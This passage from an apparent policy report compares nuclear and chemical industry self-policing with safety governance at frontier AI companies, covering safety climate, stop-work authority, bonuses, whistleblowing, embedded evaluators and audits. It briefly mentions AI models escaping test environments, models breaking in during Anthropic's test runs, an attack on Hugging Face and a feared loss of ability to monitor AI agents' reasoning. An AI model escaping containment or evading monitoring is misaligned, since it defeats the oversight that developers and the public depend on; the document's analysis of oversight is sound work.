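| Result of a bad report | An offer of help | Possible loss of the certificate | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance, possible referral to the regulator |
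| Who belongs | About a tenth of chemical firms, mostly large | Members of the association | Every operator of a commercial reactor |
| Government's role | Enforces the law separately | The same | Licenses plants and can close them |

Chemical companies shared a reputation too, so a shared fate was not enough by itself to make self-policing work. King and Lenox think part of the trouble was that polluting hurts a chemical company's business mainly if the public minds, whereas fishermen who overfish lose their own catch. A chemical trade association can therefore try to change public opinion instead of reducing pollution. The nuclear industry had the same temptation, but it had far fewer companies, all of which belonged to INPO, and a second meltdown would have been very hard to explain away.

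Competition also mattered. In the 1980s most American utilities sold electricity at regulated prices in separate territories, so they lost little by helping one another. Chemical firms are rivals, and competition law limits the penalties they may impose on each other. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, also mention the regulator, which he called the "gorilla in the closet". Because the two industries differed in all these ways at once, we cannot tell from the comparison which difference mattered most. Certification produced no measurable improvement, which suggests that outside checks achieve little when they cover paperwork and carry no serious penalty.

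### How far the comparison carries to research

INPO's model is hard to apply even to another industrial process, such as offshore drilling. Oil & Gas Journal lists the obstacles: more companies than in nuclear power, rigs that move, several right ways to drill a well, competition law, and trade secrets that operators want to keep from inspectors. Biological research has most of these problems, because thousands of laboratories do different things. There are about as few frontier AI companies as nuclear utilities, which should make peer inspection easier. But they compete fiercely, and an inspector on loan from a rival would see the work each company most wants to keep secret.

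Reactor inspectors also know what a well-run plant looks like, because designs change slowly and people with decades of experience can recognise a bad habit in a control room. A new pathogen or a more capable AI model may be dangerous in ways that nobody has seen before. Inspectors of research could still check that a laboratory seals its cabinets or that an AI company ran the tests it promised, and they would probably catch some carelessness. But they would be less able to judge whether those were the right precautions. If they only checked that a company has a procedure, they would be doing roughly what the chemical industry's auditors did.

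Outcomes would also be harder to count. Researchers could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because a law forced both members and non-members to report their emissions. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and the nanomaterial companies that had no exposure data are an example. Laboratories could count spills and infections, and AI companies could count the times a model escaped its test environment, but neither can count how often strangers misuse a published method years later.

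The effect of self-policing is even harder to detect when few organisations are involved. Suppose 20 organisations do a kind of dangerous research and each has a 4% chance of a serious accident in a year, about the rate that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's larger estimate implies for chemical plants outside Responsible Care. Over ten years there would be about eight accidents. If self-policing halved the risk, there would be about four, but even without self-policing there would be four or fewer about one time in ten. It makes no sense to wait for accident figures when a catastrophe is likely to happen once in a century or less, so outsiders would have to judge the inspections instead.

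The accident results are somewhat encouraging for hazards that threaten the people who create them. A laboratory head does not want to catch the virus, and an AI company does not want its own model loose in its network, so both may follow good advice without much enforcement. Harm that falls mainly on strangers, such as the misuse of a published method or a released model, is more like pollution. For those hazards, the chemical industry's record is a reason not to rely on a code that members enforce on themselves.

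The federal government can at least cut off funding to American biologists who hold its grants. AI companies and privately funded laboratories could set up a body with inspections, grades and meetings of chief executives like INPO's, but the United States has no regulator like the NRC for them, so the body would have nowhere similar to report a member that ignored it.

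## Which arrangements inside a firm make a safety commitment hold?

Without a regulator like the one for nuclear power, whether a frontier AI company keeps its safety promises depends heavily on its internal arrangements, such as who can stop a project and what happens to people who object. Much of the best evidence on these arrangements comes from factories, where minor injuries happen often enough for researchers to count.

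### What staff learn from their own manager

The psychologist Dov Zohar first measured safety climate in 1980, with a questionnaire for workers in 20 Israeli factories. The workers said, for example, whether careful people won promotion, whether the pace of work left time for precautions, and how much standing the safety officer had. Safety inspectors ranked the same factories separately, and their rankings broadly agreed with the workers' views.

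In 2009 Michael Christian and three colleagues combined the results of 90 studies of workplace safety. The correlation between safety climate and accidents was −0.39 when researchers averaged the views of a whole work group, so climate accounts for about 15% of the variation in accidents between groups (0.39² ≈ 0.15). The correlation was only −0.14 when researchers used each worker's own view. Group averages are more informative because one worker's opinion depends partly on temperament and one worker's accident record depends largely on luck.

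Accidents change what workers think about safety, so a correlation between safety climate and accidents does not show that a good climate prevents them. Jeremy Beus and colleagues concluded in 2010 that injuries predicted a company's later safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries.

In a 2000 study, Zohar surveyed 53 groups in a metal-processing plant and then counted their minor injuries over the next five months. Groups that thought their supervisor took safety seriously had fewer injuries, even after he allowed for how risky their jobs were. In 2002 he reported an experiment in which some supervisors and their bosses received weekly figures on how often workers remembered talking with the supervisors about safety. These supervisors began to discuss safety more often, minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs, while supervisors in the comparison groups carried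 on as before.

A 2005 study by Zohar and Luria of 401 work groups in 36 factories found that a company's priorities affected workers' behaviour indirectly, through the safety climate in their own group. Groups in the same factory differed because supervisors made different choices when safety conflicted with output. Detailed formal procedures reduced these differences only modestly.

In a laboratory or an AI company, the R&D manager has the supervisor's role. Staff learn how much a safety framework matters when a test result threatens a deadline, and two teams under the same framework may reach opposite conclusions. An outsider who wants to know whether a commitment holds should therefore ask several teams when they last postponed something for safety and what happened to the person who proposed the delay.

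Safety climate is still an imperfect guide to catastrophic risk. The studies mostly counted small injuries, which workers see and understand. A virology team could have an excellent safety climate for routine precautions such as wearing gloves, yet never discuss whether anyone could misuse its results.

### The power to stop work

Many hazardous industries give every worker the authority to stop a job that looks unsafe, and American regulators have required offshore oil operators to do so since 2013. Toyota's assembly-line workers pull a cord when they notice a fault, and they do it so routinely that it takes no special courage.

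The change followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, although the rig's owner, Transocean, had already given its crew this authority. In a survey that Transocean commissioned a few weeks before the explosion, 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the presidential commission on the disaster. The crew also misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed. Authority to stop work does not help if workers are afraid to use it or don't recognise the danger.

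Companies also have to tolerate false alarms. Suppose that halting a training run for a day costs $5 million, and that the accident it might prevent would cost $2 billion. A halt is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.25%. At a 0.25% chance, 399 of every 400 halts would be unnecessary. If a company questions the judgement of everyone who stops a run unnecessarily, its staff will soon be unwilling to stop runs at all.

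Whether a safety commitment holds also depends on who has authority. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on risk, and an ordinary researcher has to persuade them. A refusal achieves little if a superior can ask someone else. Allan McDonald would not sign the recommendation to launch Challenger, so another Thiokol manager signed it.

The best evidence that staff use their authority to halt runs is a record of halts, including unnecessary ones. One public example from AI is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. A company could publish the number of runs its staff halted each year without revealing anything about its methods. If the company trains models constantly, a count of zero would be a warning sign.

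### Bonuses for safety

A company can also use pay to encourage safety. It can protect the bonus of a manager who delays a project for a good reason, which removes a penalty for caution. It can go further and reward caution with a bonus for a good safety record, but that record is hard to measure.

Transocean told shareholders in 2011 that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, judged by its usual injury statistics, and it based part of its executives' bonuses on that record. Eleven people had died on Deepwater Horizon in 2010, nine of them Transocean employees. After public criticism, senior executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

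The statistics were probably accurate, but they counted mostly falls, cuts and sprains, which have little to do with the risk of a well exploding. BP had made a similar mistake before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. A panel led by the former Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had treated falling injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. *Risky Rewards* (2015), by Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen, criticises company bonus schemes in hazardous industries for the same bias towards injury rates. Managers can also lower the recorded rates by discouraging injury reports.

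In 2008, Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the official injury records of 38 construction contractors with medical claims. Contractors with a poor safety climate had failed to report 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47% at contractors with a good climate. If a firm of each kind had 100 such injuries, the one with the poor climate would report 19 and the other 53, so a bonus for a low reported rate would go to the firm with the poor climate.

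There is less evidence that safety bonuses cause the under-reporting. GAO reported in 2012 that few researchers had studied the question. The two studies that tested for an effect had found none, although several experts believed that certain schemes discouraged reports. The effect of financial targets on safety is clearer. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in 2017 that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when American companies met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts. This suggests that managers cut corners to meet financial targets, and they could do the same to meet safety targets.

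In dangerous research, cutting a manager's bonus for every reported incident would be a serious mistake. When Anthropic reviewed its past test runs, it found break-ins by its own models. Under such a bonus, the managers who ordered the review would have lost money. It would be safer to reward managers for what they control, such as finished tests, prompt reports of near misses and completed repairs. A company can also hold back part of a bonus until late harms have had time to appear. Britain applies a version of this to senior bankers, whose employers can reclaim bonuses for at least seven years.

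### Staff and computing power that product teams cannot take

OpenAI did not keep its promise to give alignment research a fifth of its computing power, partly because the people who allocated the chips had products to deliver. Reserving resources for a safety team works only if the team can use them without asking those people.

NASA had a similar problem. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the investigation board found that the shuttle programme's safety staff depended on the programme for money. It recommended a technical authority with its own funds from NASA headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board was judging one organisation and did not compare many. The survey of biosafety officers is consistent with its view: officers in larger teams more often said that their institution reviewed experiments beyond what the rules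 required.

Outsiders could check such a reserve if companies reported it. Chan and colleagues think companies could track their number of researchers and distribution of computing power relatively easily, and suggest that outsiders could estimate both from public sources. They accept that some figures may be too sensitive to publish, in which case companies could share them confidentially with auditors or officials.

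Their work also shows why reserving only staff for safety could become less effective. As AI systems take over research tasks, a team's output depends less on its headcount and more on how many AI agents it can run. A safety team with a tenth of the researchers but a fiftieth of the computing power would fall steadily behind. Even an equal share might not be enough, because success in safety research is harder to measure and may therefore be harder to automate.

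Managers can also meet a quota by labeling borderline projects as safety work, because some research serves both safety and capabilities. An outside reviewer could check a sample of projects, but two honest reviewers might classify many of them differently.

### Committees and trusts above the chief executive

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal power over releases. It is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safeguards or halt a release.

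Kolter told the Associated Press soon afterwards that the committee could ask for a delay until the company had met its conditions. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. A committee that never intervenes may be strong, since managers may not bring it models it would reject, or it may always agree. Publishing how often the committee asked for changes would help outsiders tell the difference.

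A committee can act only on what it knows. Helen Toner, a member of the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, has said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman's reinstatement showed that staff and investors can defeat a board with full legal authority. A committee would probably find it easier to delay one model than to remove a popular chief executive.

Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. The Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors and was designed by Anthropic to choose a majority over time. It cannot veto a model, so if it disagreed with a release, it would have to act through the directors it had chosen or replace them later. That could take longer than six weeks, which is how long Anthropic recently delayed a training run.

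The Trust also could not protect Anthropic's pledge to stop training. The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that contained the pledge let the board amend the policy "in consultation with" the Trust, so the trustees could advise against removing the pledge but not block its removal. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust arrangement without the trustees' agreement. As far as the public knows, neither the Trust nor OpenAI's committee has blocked a model.

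### Protection for people who speak up

A board that depends on managers for information needs another source, and employees can be one if the company doesn't punish them for it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. The company then released former employees from the agreements. Two months later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also forbidden criticism, and said the company would not enforce them.

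California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of a critical safety incident. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report and brief the company's directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

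Engineers outside safety work get little from these provisions, and an employee who thinks a test is poorly designed may not be able to point to a specific danger. The legal process also helps only after a researcher's career has been damaged, and other companies may still be reluctant to hire one who wins.

Staff also have to know about a reporting channel and trust it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI was the only leading AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. There is less evidence on trust. The Ethics and Compliance Initiative, an American association, found that 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation. This figure covers all kinds of companies and relies on employees' own judgement of what counts as retaliation. AI companies could ask their staff each year whether they would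 use an anonymous hotline, as Sutton asked biodefence researchers, and publish the answers. It would be better for an outside body to run the survey, because people who distrust their employer may also distrust its survey.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the evaluation nonprofit, during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to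 outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account, saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers described. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and repeated its commitment to outside assessors.

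The public evidence fits both accounts. Companies have good reason to punish leaks, and a company that respects employees' privacy probably wouldn't publish the details. But a company that wanted to discourage contact with evaluators could give the same explanation. OpenAI dismissed three people with similar concerns at about the same time, which could mean that it targeted their views or they had shared material with one another. A written finding from someone independent of the research leaders would be more informative than either side's statements. The researchers had addressed their letter partly to the Safety and Security Committee, which could commission such a finding.

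The dismissals may discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is true. The company has not said which conversations broke the rules, so a cautious employee will also avoid conversations that were allowed. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers feared this effect. OpenAI could reduce it by telling staff in advance what they may share with each evaluator. SB 53 may not help, because it does not protect reports made to outside evaluators.

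### Evaluators with a desk in the building

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators can see what an outside tester misses. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that nobody could have foreseen the Hugging Face attack by testing a finished model, because the danger arose much earlier in development. Some of the risk also depends on the developer's monitoring and habits, which a tester who receives only a model cannot examine.

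METR's work at Anthropic shows what good access can achieve. Its staff spent eleven weeks there from 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, which held about fifteen interviews. McCandlish, now Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that this assessment began before the September pledge and was separate from it.

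Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published results that the company had reason to dislike. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much its progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider without access to private data could hardly have reached that conclusion.

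Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Their central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The missing evidence matters a great deal because that range is so wide.

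McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, since faster rivals would increase the risks that worry METR, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interest in secrecy. A neutral person with access to the full report could decide disputed redactions while still protecting genuine secrets.

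The evaluators brought in under the September pledge have obtained very different terms. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

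| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
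| Publication | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information | One report, on released models only |
| Right to discuss the limits | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions | Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme, telling NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she also objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must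 involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with anyone the company has not approved. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of assessors and that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but he agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. The difference seems large enough to justify the criticism, though the pilots have barely begun and a company may sensibly start with limited access.

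OpenAI's rule about conversations with employees is harder to defend. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. This protects readers from rumours, but an employee who reports a skipped test may be the only source, and OpenAI could then block publication by refusing to confirm the report. Apollo has the right to disclose such a refusal, which helps because it would make readers suspicious.

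Evaluators can influence a company even when they can't publish everything they find. Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, including what it cannot publish, so a bad result would reach people with the power to halt a release. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and expected the company to revise the public version, so outside comments can change what a company publishes. But no evaluator can stop a project. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. According to The Business Times, Amodei now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators and give the government power to halt dangerous development.

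### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The strongest evidence on this question comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year experiment there. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure was 59%.

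For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

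The AI evaluators METR and Transluce avoid part of this problem by taking no payment from the companies they assess, although the companies provide computing resources. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company. But Anthropic also uses Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers, so Accenture gains when Anthropic does well. At OpenAI, the assessor Goodfire will work mainly for the company's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

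Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access. A nonprofit whose reputation rests on testing unreleased models has a reason not to anger the companies that provide them. METR's reports on Anthropic suggest that it can resist this pressure, but a whole system of evaluation can't safely rely on one evaluator's integrity. All frontier companies could contribute to a fund that assigns evaluators for fixed terms. There might not be enough independent evaluators, since few organisations can do the work and many of their staff have worked at the companies or might want to.

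### Audits required by law

State laws have started to replace some voluntary checks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An earlier draft would also have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits.

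The main weakness of the voluntary pilots is that a company can end them when they become inconvenient. A legal duty removes that freedom, but an annual audit is slow for this industry. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so an auditor who came once a year would often examine models the company had already replaced. Embedded evaluators could watch decisions as managers make them, and an auditor could check afterwards that the company had given the evaluators the access it promised.

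What the auditor checks matters as much. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, the company can pass more easily by promising less. The chemical industry's auditors certified management systems, and researchers found no effect on emissions or accidents.

Publishing the result where investors will read it may add pressure. Hans Christensen and colleagues studied an American law that made listed mining companies include their safety records in their financial reports. They found in 2017 that citations for violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, although the records were already available on a government website. Productivity also fell by about 0.9%. Now that Anthropic is listed, the same method could apply to a frontier AI company, though injuries in a mine are much easier to count than the dangers of an AI model.

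An audit takes up a much larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. A team of Apollo's size, six people for four months, does two person-years of work. If each person costs $500,000 a year, the audit costs $1 million, which is less than a hundredth of 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue but 5% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $20 million. The company must also provide secure computers and take researchers away from their work to answer questions. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares start-ups, but it could miss a small company with a dangerous model and would miss a small biotechnology firm whose one project involves a dangerous virus. For such firms, a visit from a shared inspector who checks only the hazardous project would cost far less than a resident team.
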